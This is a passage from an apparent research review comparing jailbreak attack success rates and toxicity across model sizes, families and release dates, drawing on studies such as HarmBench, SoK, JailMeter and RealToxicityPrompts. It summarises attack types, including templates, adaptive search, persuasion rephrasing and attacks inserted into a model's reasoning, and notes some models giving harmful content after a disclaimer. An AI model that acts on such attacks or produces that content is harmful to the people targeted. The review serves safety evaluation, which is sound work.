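Mixtral-8x7B fails more often than its size would suggest. It has 47 billion parameters but complied with 41.0% of the requests in templates, compared with 17.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters, about 13 billion, for each piece of text. By that count, it falls between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, and its ASR is about what its size would suggest. The mixture-of-experts design is probably not the cause, since DeepSeek-V3 also uses it and had an ASR of 12.0%. Mixtral is the oldest of the twelve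 models, so its age could explain the result equally well.

To find out why Phi holds up, Pal also recorded activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text, in two of the models for 120 pairs of refusals and compliant replies. Pal reduced the activations to two dimensions and measured how well a straight boundary could separate the two groups, using Cohen's *d*, the distance between the groups' averages divided by the spread within each group. For Phi-3.5-mini, *d* was 6.78 on direct requests and 3.97 under templates, so the groups stayed far apart. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 1.58 to 0.36, and the groups overlapped almost completely.

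The templates may therefore blur the distinction between refusing and complying in the weaker model. But the two models come from different developers and one is more than seven times larger, so the probe can't show whether size or training made the difference. It also can't show that the separation causes refusals. Testing that would require changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. Comparing Phi with Llama-3.2-3B would have been a better test of the effect of training.

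### Families in which larger models were no safer

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found no link between size and robustness within model families from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tested six families against four types of attack, and attack success rates varied a great deal between families. They concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

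Their conditions were better controlled than Pal's, since every model used greedy decoding and had the same limit on reply length. They also counted a clear attempt at a harmful task as a success even if the result was wrong, such as malicious code that would not run, which kept incompetent models from looking safe. Requests for copyrighted text were the exception, because success required reproducing the actual words. The largest models had higher ASRs on these requests, probably because the smaller ones could not recite the text. In *EasyJailbreak* (2024), the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna were also slightly easier to attack than the 7-billion-parameter ones.

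In some families, larger models do worse. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models that DeepSeek had distilled from a larger one. For an attack that tunes a string of text to the target model, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from about 33% at the smallest size to 55% at the largest, with a dip to 35.90% at 14 billion parameters. Other attacks' ASR varied less between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, staying within about 2 percentage points for direct requests and about 3 for jailbreaks written by people.

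These figures are uncertain because the paper gives the same five numbers for two different attacks, and at least one set is probably a copying error. The results on direct requests may explain why size did not help. All five models complied with 34% to 42% of these requests, far more than any model in Pal's study. Wu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's open models had relatively little safety training. If so, a more capable version would understand requests better but would have learned to refuse few of them, so it would mostly be better at carrying them out.

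More recent tests add further patterns:

- In *SSP-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 gave unsafe replies to 6.2% of prompts at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models sometimes began with an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content in full.
- In *JailBound* (2026), medium-sized models were the most vulnerable. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a higher ASR than both its smaller and its larger siblings, and the same was true of the 9-billion version of Qwen3.5 and the 12-billion version of Gemma.
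- In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026), size made almost no difference. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters had ASRs of 99%, 96% and 97%. A 4-billion-parameter version with different post-training had an ASR of 73%, so training mattered more than size in this range.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement may come from the range of sizes tested. Pal points out that HarmBench's comparison started at about 7 billion parameters, while the small models in the newer study mostly had between 0.5 and 3 billion. If models learn to recognise plainly harmful requests somewhere below 7 billion parameters, a comparison that starts there will miss the improvement. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pal's largest fall for Qwen came between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the range in which Mazeika and colleagues found no effect of size. The host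 and settings also changed at that step, which is one possible reason for the fall.

The type of attack also matters. A fixed template is the same for every model, so a model that is better at recognising harm has an advantage. An optimised attack searches for whatever works on its target, which can make up for some of that advantage. Other attacks depend on the target's own skill. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) tested an attack that exploits a model's reasoning, and attack success rates were about 8 to 12 points higher on average for larger models in the same family. The difference is small enough for judge error to matter, but its direction fits Wang and colleagues' finding that more capable small models fail more often under some elaborate jailbreaks.

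Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of attack type more directly in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They again used DeepSeek's distilled models, this time from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and sent each one 200 harmful requests with short jailbreak prompts. In one condition, the attack was in the user's message. In the other, the user asked a harmless question and the researchers placed an almost identically worded attack in the model's own reasoning.

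Larger models resisted better when the attack was in the user's message. When it was in the model's reasoning, the smallest model resisted best, and two other model families showed the same pattern. The small models often ignored the inserted text and went on answering the harmless question, so some of their resistance didn't come from recognising harm and refusing. The opposite trends can't come from the training recipe or the choice of questions, because the models and requests were the same in both conditions.

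Attack type doesn't explain all the results. Wu and colleagues found that larger models showed no improvement in resisting jailbreaks written by people, although these jailbreaks are similar to the templates in Pal's study. The amount of safety training in each family is a plausible reason, but none of these studies varied it.

### The MLCommons resilience gap

The MLCommons benchmark, which Maple and colleagues published in October 2026, also compares smaller and larger models, but mostly across families. Its main measure is the resilience gap, the fall in the share of safe replies when testers put the same requests inside jailbreaks:

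$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe replies}_{\text{direct}} - \text{safe replies}_{\text{jailbreak}}$$

Across the eight models, 88.92% of replies to direct requests were safe, compared with 81.35% under jailbreaks, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the smaller class, with up to 31 billion parameters, which implies an average gap near zero for the larger class.

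The smaller class contained only three models: Google's Gemma 3N E4B, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The result for Qwen may be too high, because the team used that model to help write the prompts for one attack and to choose settings for the others. The smaller class's average also depends on where the two classes are divided. Maple and colleagues put Gemma 4 31B in the larger class, and it gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than on direct requests. Moving it to the smaller class would bring its average below 16 points. Because the gap is in percentage points, some of it may reflect a higher failure rate on direct requests.

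Two other large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, also gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or they may have misread the disguised requests. The judge may also have misunderstood some replies. On a set of replies labelled by people, it marked 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Its false alarm rate must have been lower on the benchmark, or it would have marked at least 37.9% of replies under attack as unsafe, rather than 18.65%. Its error rate on the benchmark is therefore unknown, and so is whether that rate differs between small and large models. Maple and colleagues describe the finding about size as preliminary.

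## Comparisons of older and newer models

Many of the small models that people still download are also old, so some of the apparent effect of size may be due to age. Some researchers test models from several years and developers together. Others compare one developer's successive releases, which keeps the company and much of its approach constant. Neither design separates the effect of better training methods from the effect of more safety work, because newer models usually benefit from both.

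### Ten models from 2023 to 2025

In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models against 13 jailbreaks, using the 200 harmful requests in HarmBench. A language model and a safety classifier judged the replies, and people settled any disagreements. The researchers later repeated the test on nine of the models with new requests, chosen to overlap as little as possible with HarmBench. The table gives each model's average attack success rate. The averages in the last column were calculated from the published results for each attack.

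| Model | Year | Weights | HarmBench requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2023 | Closed | 59.2% | 46.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2023 | Downloadable | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | Downloadable | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | Downloadable | 56.6% | 51.8% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | Closed | 16.8% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Downloadable | 61.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | Closed | 35.1% | 43.2% |
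| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | Closed | 23.6% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | Closed | 23.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | Downloadable | 61.8% | 61.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that recent models are far more robust than earlier ones. On the HarmBench requests, the average failure rate fell from about 61% for the 2023 models to 44% for 2024 and 36% for 2025. But rates for the 2024 models range from 16.8% to 61.6%, a wider gap than the one between the 2023 and 2025 averages. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B failed as often as Mistral-7B, which is older and many times smaller. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues acknowledge these two exceptions and write that scale and stronger reasoning do not guarantee safety.

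Their division into generations also doesn't follow release dates. They call models from before 2025 legacy models but count o1-mini among the latest, even though it came out in 2024, the same year as Qwen2.5-7B.

Whether a model's weights are downloadable predicts its result better than its release year does. The five downloadable models show no downward trend, and the newest has almost the same rate as the oldest. All the improvement comes from closed models, where the rate fell from 59.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to between 17% and 35% for the four later ones. The developers of those four may have put more effort into safety, and a hosted model can also have filters that a downloaded copy lacks. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

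Xu and colleagues suggest three reasons for the improvement: training models to reason about safety rules before answering, extensive red-teaming, and several layers of safeguards. All three are plausible, but the study didn't vary any of them. They list the reasoning training only for o1-mini in their summary of how each developer trained its model, so it is a doubtful explanation for Claude's and Gemini's results.

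The improvement in newer models also depends on the attack. A template combined with an adaptive search succeeded on at least 91% of requests for each of the four older models, but on at most 5% for each of the four later closed models. When the attack hid the request inside a harmless-looking task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with 79.5% of requests, only slightly less than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 83.0%.

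### Training on the test

HarmBench came out in early 2024, so developers of later models could have trained on its requests, deliberately or by collecting them from the web. A model that had learned to refuse those 200 requests would look more robust than it is, so the models were tested again on new requests.

According to Xu and colleagues, newer models led older ones by 40.2 percentage points on HarmBench and by 36.0 on the new requests, so exposure to the benchmark explains little of the lead. But these figures compare only two of the older models (Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) with the two most robust newer ones (o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Across all nine models, grouped as the researchers group them, the newer models' lead shrinks from about 15 points on HarmBench to about 6 on the new requests.

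Claude did slightly better on the new requests than on HarmBench, which is good evidence that its robustness doesn't depend on having seen the benchmark. The rate for o1-mini rose by 9 points while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell by 13, halving the gap between OpenAI's two models. Under two of the attacks, Qwen2.5-Max's rate was zero on HarmBench requests but 74% and 66% on the new ones. Familiarity with the benchmark could explain a jump that large, but so could a change in the hosted model or an error in the results.

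Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on HarmBench, the benchmark used in the test, and attacked them again. Their average attack success rate fell from 60.0% to 32.1%, still well above the 19.8% for o1-mini and Claude. Xu and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that the newer models' robustness has other causes. But training on a single public benchmark closed about 70% of the original gap, which is a lot for such an easy intervention.

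The fine-tuned models also improved by 26 points on the new requests, so they had apparently learned to refuse harmful requests more generally, not just those in the benchmark. If so, exposure to a benchmark can make a model somewhat more robust as well as inflate its score. Two problems make this result less certain. The experiment included no harmless requests, so the models may have started refusing more of everything. The paper also gives the same 13 numbers for fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench and fine-tuned Qwen on the new requests, and one set is probably a copying error.

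### The age of the attacks

An old model faces attacks that nobody had invented when its developer trained it, whereas a new model's developer could study those attacks in advance. This favours the new model even if its training methods are no better.

*SoK* dates each of its 13 attacks, which allows a rough check of whether later attacks explain the older models' high attack success rates. Five attacks are from 2023 and eight are from 2024 or 2025. The 2023 models were already weak against the attacks of their own time and did better against the later ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if later attacks were the reason. The attacks from 2023 had an average success rate of 64.2% against GPT-3.5-Turbo and 74.3% against Mistral-7B, compared with 56.0% and 54.5% for the later attacks.

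If newer models had only learned to resist well-known attacks, they would probably do well against the 2023 group and worse against the rest. Qwen2.5-Max fits that pattern, averaging 18.8% for the 2023 group and 45.3% for the rest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (30.8% and 18.4%), Gemini 2.0 Flash (34.8% and 16.6%) and o1-mini (19.3% and 15.2%) do not. The check is rough because later attacks aren't necessarily stronger. It also can't measure how the newest models would do against attacks invented after their release, since the set contains hardly any. Testers can avoid part of this problem by devising new attacks for each model and recording how many hours experts need to break it.

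This bias makes it unfair to test a 2023 model with a 2025 attack when asking whether training methods have improved. But the test is realistic for someone still running that model, because an attacker can use any method published since its release.

Attacks also tend to work best on the model they were made for. When Xu and colleagues tried prompts built against one model on other models, ten of the 13 attacks succeeded less often. The other three succeeded more often, perhaps because a prompt that fails against a well-defended model can still work on a weaker one.

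### Successive releases in the Llama and GPT series

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four Llama and eight GPT models with 60 harmful questions and 11 jailbreak methods. Attack success rates were generally lower for newer models, and the trend was particularly clear within a model family.

Their judge counts an attack as successful only if the reply shows an understanding of the harmful request and answers it completely. Older models are often less capable, so some attacks on them may fail only because the answer is confused or incomplete. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates for this reason. The strict standard should therefore make old models look safer than they are, so it is unlikely to have created the downward trend.

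The choice of prompts has the opposite effect. When a jailbreak method required a model to develop prompts against, the researchers used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, then sent the finished prompts to all 12 targets. They therefore tested many of the newer models with prompts made for an older one. Most attacks are somewhat less effective on models they weren't developed against, so this mismatch may explain part of the fall in ASR. Rebuilding the attack for each target would be a fairer test.

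The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. Its labels matched human labels on 95.15% of 330 test replies, but all of those replies came from GPT-4o-mini. Its error rate on replies from Llama 2 or the latest GPT models could be quite different.

### Have small models improved?

Most of the models in these comparisons are far too large to run on a phone. The best evidence on small models is in the survey by Wang and colleagues, which includes several generations of some model families. They ran every model without random sampling. The average in the last column covers the direct request and the 11 jailbreaks.

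| Model | Released | Direct requests | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | February 2024 | 11.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | June 2024 | 10.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | September 2024 | 12.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | April 2025 | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 2B | March 2024 | 14.3% | 32.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | March 2025 | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | April 2024 | 14.3% | 33.0% |
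| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | March 2025 | 14.3% | 27.5% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | July 2024 | 71.4% | 58.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | February 2025 | 44.3% | 52.8% |

Newer models are not generally safer than older ones. The smallest Qwen models barely changed over three generations and then became clearly worse. Qwen3-0.6B complied with 25 of the 70 direct requests and Qwen1.5-0.5B with eight, too large a difference to be explained by the choice of questions. Phi-4-mini has the same number of parameters as Phi-3-mini and the same rate on direct requests, but a lower average. SmolLM2-1.7B improved substantially on direct requests, but from a very high failure rate, and it still failed more often than any of the Qwen, Gemma or Phi models in the table.

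The Gemma averages hide large changes in opposite directions. Against templates rewritten by an algorithm, the attack success rate rose from 7.1% for the first Gemma to 85.7% for Gemma 2 and 87.1% for Gemma 3. Against one type of machine-tuned suffix, it fell from 43.7% to 15.4% and then 7.7%. The later models may be better at following long templates, which would fit the survey's overall link between capability and the success of elaborate attacks. Alternatively, the first Gemma's training may have made it refuse almost anything that resembled a jailbreak template. The success rates are compatible with both explanations. Gemma 3 1B is also half the size of the earlier two models, so its release date alone can't explain its results.

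The results for Phi-4-mini are similarly mixed. The template attack with an adaptive search succeeded on 32.9% of requests, down from 87.1% for Phi-3-mini, but the success rate of the escalating conversation rose from 37.1% to 54.3%. A developer can evidently make a small model much more resistant to one type of attack without protecting it against another.

Compliance rates varied even more erratically among Qwen models with 1.5 to 1.8 billion parameters. The first generation, released in September 2023, complied with 14.3% of direct requests, the second, in February 2024, with 52.9%, and the third, in June 2024, with 10.0%. The 0.5-billion and 4-billion-parameter models released alongside the February 2024 model both had rates of 11.4%, so the problem was confined to that one model. Its training must have differed in some way, whether by accident or through the choice of data. Comparing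 only two consecutive generations would have suggested that Qwen models were rapidly becoming less safe or more safe, depending on the pair.

### New releases that did worse

Setbacks also occur in the most advanced models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested each of three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, using two kinds of attack on every request. In one, another language model rephrased the request persuasively and had a single try. In the other, the attacking model searched through many versions of a prompt, guided by the target's replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful.

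| Model | Persuasion | Adaptive search | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% | 8.19% |

Fable 5 failed about half as often as Opus 4.8, but its successor, Fable 5.1, failed three times as often as Fable 5. With more than 15,000 attempts on each model, chance can't account for the difference. Fable 5.1 had the higher failure rate no matter how many judges had to agree, and when all five had to agree, its rate was five times that of Fable 5.

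Part of the change comes from how often the models replied. Fable 5 returned text for 56.1% of the attempts and Fable 5.1 for 76.4%, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among attempts that produced a reply, the success rates under adaptive search were much closer, at 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. Under persuasion they stayed far apart, at 0.69% and 9.50%. Franco therefore regards the persuasion result as a real loss of robustness, and the adaptive search result as largely a difference in how often the models replied. Without harmless requests for comparison, it is hard to say whether Fable 5's empty replies were appropriate refusals or over-refusals.

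The main weakness of the comparison is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, with a newer language model writing the attacks. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should raise success rates by a similar factor for both kinds of attack, whereas the observed increase was concentrated in persuasion. That argument isn't entirely convincing, because a single persuasive message depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while an adaptive search can make up for a mediocre attacker by trying again. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the matter, but Franco acknowledges that nobody has done so. The direction of the change is fairly credible, but its size is much less certain.

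Fable 5.1 resisted adaptive search better than Fable 5 did on requests involving child safety. The attack's success rate fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, although the attacker was stronger, which should have raised the rate. But on requests about psychological manipulation, the success rate against Fable 5.1 over the two attacks was 45.6%, the highest for any model on any of the 55 topics. Testing one version is therefore a poor substitute for testing the next, even when the version number changes only slightly.

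Comparisons between releases may also miss some declines in safety, because outsiders can test only the models that a developer publishes. If a company holds back models that fail its tests, its published models can improve steadily even though some of the models it trains get worse. Developers that release whatever they train will show more of these declines, which may be one reason why the small downloadable models look so erratic.

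### Hosted models change and downloaded ones don't

A developer can retrain a hosted model or add a filter to it without changing its name, so two tests run a few months apart may measure different systems. Xu and colleagues give dated versions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Max, but only the general name for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI updated several times after its release. The model they list under 2023 may therefore be a later revision.

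Changes in a hosted model are hard to tell apart from ordinary variation between tests. *SoK* reports two sets of HarmBench results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and one attack's success rate is 18.5% in the first and 37.0% in the second. A change to the hosted model could explain the gap, but the two sets of results for Mistral-7B also differ by up to 25 percentage points on a single attack, even though its weights are fixed. Mistral's average over all 13 attacks differs by less than 2 points, so comparisons between old and new models are more reliable when they use many attacks rather than one.

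Developers also retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat earlier tests on them or try newer attacks. The old models that can still be tested are mostly downloadable, while many of the strongest new models are closed. So a comparison of old and new models can easily become a comparison of downloadable and closed ones, as it largely did in *SoK*.

Downloaded weights are much easier to test repeatedly, but their weaknesses remain until the user replaces the weights. If researchers publish a new jailbreak, the developer of a hosted model can respond for all its users at once. A small model downloaded to a phone in 2024 keeps the same weights, so it can become easier to break as the number of known attacks grows.

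## Toxic language across model sizes

A model can produce toxic language while completing an ordinary sentence, whereas testing refusal requires a harmful request and often a jailbreak. Researchers have measured toxicity in models with and without safety training, so the results show how size alone affects toxicity and what training changes.

### Measuring toxicity

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard method for measuring toxic language in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected 100,000 English sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had models continue the first half. Toxic text is rare online, so they drew equal numbers of sentences from each of four bands of toxicity. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each prompt.

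Google's Perspective API, a classifier that websites use to moderate comments, then scored every continuation from 0 to 1. The score estimates how likely the text is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues counted a continuation as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

They summarised the scores in two ways. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the score of the worst continuation for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation is toxic. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation *j* for prompt *i*, and there are *N* prompts:

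$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j s_{ij} \qquad \text{TP} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } \max_j s_{ij} \ge 0.5}{N}$$

Suppose a model writes three continuations for each of two prompts. The first three score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for toxicity, and the second three score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The highest scores for the two prompts are 0.7 and 0.4, which average to an expected maximum toxicity of 0.55. One of the two prompts has a toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 50%, even though only one of the six continuations is toxic and the average score is 0.30.

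Both measures rise with the number of continuations, just as attack success rates rise with the number of attempts. Some researchers therefore report average toxicity, the mean score of all continuations, which doesn't have this problem.

### Models without safety training

Gehman and colleagues tested base models, which have had only pretraining. GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 they used, but the two were almost equally toxic. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 50% for GPT-3 and 48% for GPT-2. GPT-1, which is about the same size as that version of GPT-2, reached 60%, probably because it was trained on books that contained a lot of toxic text.

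An experiment that kept GPT-2's number of parameters fixed supports the view that training data matters. When Gehman and colleagues continued the model's pretraining on some of the least toxic documents in a web collection, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23%. It rose to 77% when they used some of the most toxic documents instead.

Later papers compared more sizes within a family. DeepMind's Gopher family runs from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the toxicity of Gopher models' responses to toxic prompts rose with model size up to about 7.1 billion parameters, then levelled off. Without a prompt, toxicity was low and didn't rise with size. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) reports average toxicity scores of 0.106, 0.104, 0.107 and 0.128 for models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, so nearly all of the rise came between the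 33 and 65 billion models.

The best-controlled comparison is by Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*. They had each model in Pythia, a family of base models all trained on the same data, write ten continuations of long English web texts.

| Pythia model | Average toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.210 | 37.5% |
| 160 million | 0.249 | 43.0% |
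| 410 million | 0.295 | 46.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.312 | 48.7% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.323 | 48.6% |
| 12 billion | 0.328 | 49.3% |

The smallest models were the least toxic, and most of the increase in toxicity with size came below 1 billion parameters. Across base models from different families, however, the correlation between size and toxicity was only 0.015. *LLaMA* had already suggested that the relationship might hold only within a family, which makes sense if differences in training data affect toxicity more than differences in size.

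### Why better imitators can be more toxic

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what comes next. After an insulting opening, more insults are a reasonable prediction, so a model that recognises the tone will produce them. A weaker model is more likely to lose track of the context and write something bland. The smallest base models therefore have low toxicity partly because they are less capable, much as some small models have low attack success rates because they can't follow a jailbreak.

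Imitation is only part of the explanation. In Jain and colleagues' base models, the toxicity of the continuation had a correlation of 0.65 with that of the prompt. In the original sentences behind *RealToxicityPrompts*, the correlation between the two halves was −0.08, so the human writers didn't tend to follow a toxic first half with a toxic second half. That correlation is low partly because the sentences were chosen by their overall toxicity, and one toxic half is enough to give a sentence a high score. But *GLaM* (2021), which reports the same tendency in a Google model, also points to a common problem with large models, that prompts can influence them too strongly.

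Larger models are also better at recognising toxic text. In *Scaling Language Models*, Gopher models of different sizes classified comments as toxic or harmless after seeing a few examples. The smaller models did no better than guessing. The largest reached an AUC of about 0.76, meaning that it rated a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one about 76% of the time. However, a base model isn't trained to use this ability to avoid producing toxic text.

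When DeepMind's researchers placed a description of a polite, respectful assistant before each question, toxicity no longer rose with model size. It tended to fall slightly as models grew from 117 million parameters upwards, except on the most toxic prompts. The researchers suggest that larger models were better at taking the description into account.

A single instruction to continue the text respectfully worked less well for LLaMA. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average toxicity score from 0.106 to 0.081 but raised the 65-billion-parameter model's from 0.128 to 0.141. Good behaviour that depends on a prompt is also easy to undo. An automated attack still got Gopher to insult its user when the model had been prompted to be polite.

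### What safety training changed

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports toxicity results for base models and for the chat models made from them with supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Meta prompted the models with ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, and used a separate classifier to label the replies. The table gives the percentage of replies classified as toxic.

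| Parameters | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| 13 billion | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| 34 billion | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| 70 billion | 24.60% | 0.01% |

The base models show no steady trend with size, and safety training practically eliminated the differences between sizes. Meta deliberately left toxic text in the pretraining data, so filtering doesn't explain the low rates. Other developers' tuned models with 7 billion parameters had higher rates, at 7.89% for Falcon-instruct and 16.33% for MPT-instruct. At that size, the developer's choices made a bigger difference than a tenfold change in size did within either column of the table.

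The zeros on ToxiGen are weaker evidence of safety than they seem because, according to *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), Meta's safety work had already covered the biases it tests. The same pair of 7-billion-parameter models showed a much smaller improvement on other prompts. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024), the overall toxicity rate fell only from 9.2% for the base model to 6.3% for the chat model, and on one group of prompts it rose from 7.0% to 15.0%.

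A test on which every model scores near zero also can't show whether size matters, but Jain and colleagues' prompts drew some toxicity from every model. Average toxicity for Llama 2-Chat was between 0.09 and 0.10 at 7 billion parameters, 0.078 at 13 billion and 0.088 at 70 billion, compared with about 0.27 for the 7-billion-parameter base model. In Tulu 2, another tuned family, the middle size was slightly more toxic than the others. The differences were small in both families, and Jain and colleagues found no conclusive effect of size after tuning.

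### Tuned models under 5 billion parameters

Tuning can also make small models less toxic, but some barely improve. Jain and colleagues found that average toxicity for StableLM 2 1.6B fell from 0.303 in the base model to 0.173 in a tuned version. Three versions of TinyLlama-1.1B, each with a different kind of preference training, scored between 0.299 and 0.301, about as high as models with no tuning. The TinyLlama tests were only in English and the StableLM tests covered several languages, so the gap between the two families is approximate. Jain and colleagues suspect that the preference data matters more than the training method.

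BLOOMZ-560M was both the smallest and the least toxic of the multilingual models in Jain and colleagues' study. Its replies averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and were often of poor quality. Short replies have less room for offensive content, so the researchers doubt that the model's low toxicity score reflects safer behaviour.

More recent figures don't show small models doing worse either. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used ToxiGen prompts as a stress test and found toxic text in 33.7% of replies from Llama 3.2 3B, 37.1% from Qwen2.5 7B, 38.3% from Llama 3 8B and 39.5% from Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest model did slightly better than the others, but it was also released later than the two larger Llama models. These rates are so far above Llama 2-Chat's zeros that the prompts or the scoring must have differed substantially, so they don't show that Llama models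 got worse.

Tuned models still often produce toxic text when given toxic prompts. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) compared base and tuned versions of two models. For Llama 3.1 8B, tuning cut the toxicity probability from 20.33% to 2.58% on non-toxic prompts, but only from 98.75% to 62.79% on toxic ones. The tuned Mistral 7B had a toxicity probability of 79.26% on toxic prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe this measure as an average score, which can't be right because 98.75% is higher than the expected maximum of 0.84 for the same model. The figures are probably shares of prompts, as in the measure's original definition.

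Later training can also bring toxicity back. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary tuned models with versions trained further in step-by-step reasoning. On toxic prompts, the average score was 17.72% for the ordinary models and 41.93% for those fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the score less, to 31.37%. Telling the models to avoid toxic language hardly helped the fine-tuned ones, which still scored 40.89%. A small model can therefore become more toxic because of how its developer taught it to reason.

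Developers publish little evidence that would settle the question for current models. Kini and colleagues checked the technical reports for eight models or model families, including Qwen3, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, and found no toxicity results.

### Personas and other languages

A persona prompt asks a model to answer as a particular character. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which some personas made ChatGPT up to six times as toxic as it was under its default settings. It is less clear whether personas affect small models more. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025), for instance, covers Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini but none of the smaller Llama or Qwen models. As with jailbreaks, a test would need harmless personas for comparison, because a weak model may fail to play the role.

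Among the 17 languages that Jain and colleagues tested, BLOOMZ's average toxicity rose from 0.142 at 560 million parameters to 0.182 at 7.1 billion in those with plenty of training text, and from 0.163 to 0.222 in those with the least. The increase was somewhat larger in the languages with less training text. Part of the increase may again come from the smallest model's short replies.

*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) tested models in Singapore's languages, partly by having them write hateful tweets. Models tended to produce more toxic text in languages with less training data, such as Tamil and Malay, and this pattern held across model families and sizes. Llama 3.1 also had a high toxicity rate in Chinese, so plenty of training text doesn't guarantee low toxicity.

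### What a toxicity score can show

Toxicity tests can reveal failures that occur without a jailbreak. Gehman and colleagues found that every base model they tested could be expected to write something toxic within 100 attempts, even without a prompt. *DecodingTrust* (2023) found a toxicity probability of only about 1% for OpenAI's later GPT models on non-toxic prompts, compared with the 50% Gehman and colleagues had found for GPT-3.

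Progress on toxicity also seems more widespread than progress against jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues found that only closed models had become more robust to jailbreaks, whereas *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found no substantial difference in toxicity between open and proprietary models. It may be easier to teach a model to avoid toxic language than to resist deliberate attacks.

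But a toxicity score depends heavily on the classifier. Gehman and colleagues agreed with Perspective's ratings on 88% of a sample of web documents but on only 80% of passages written by GPT-2. Perspective relies a great deal on swearwords and tends to overrate the toxicity of harmless text that mentions minority groups or uses African American English. It can also miss subtler hostility.

Jain and colleagues compared Perspective with Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content more generally. Their scores correlated well (r = 0.78), but a diary entry full of swearing about a bad day scored 0.93 on Perspective and 0.008 on Llama Guard. A passage about buying marijuana seeds scored 0.08 on Perspective and 0.93 on Llama Guard. A model can therefore avoid toxic language almost completely and still help with harmful requests.

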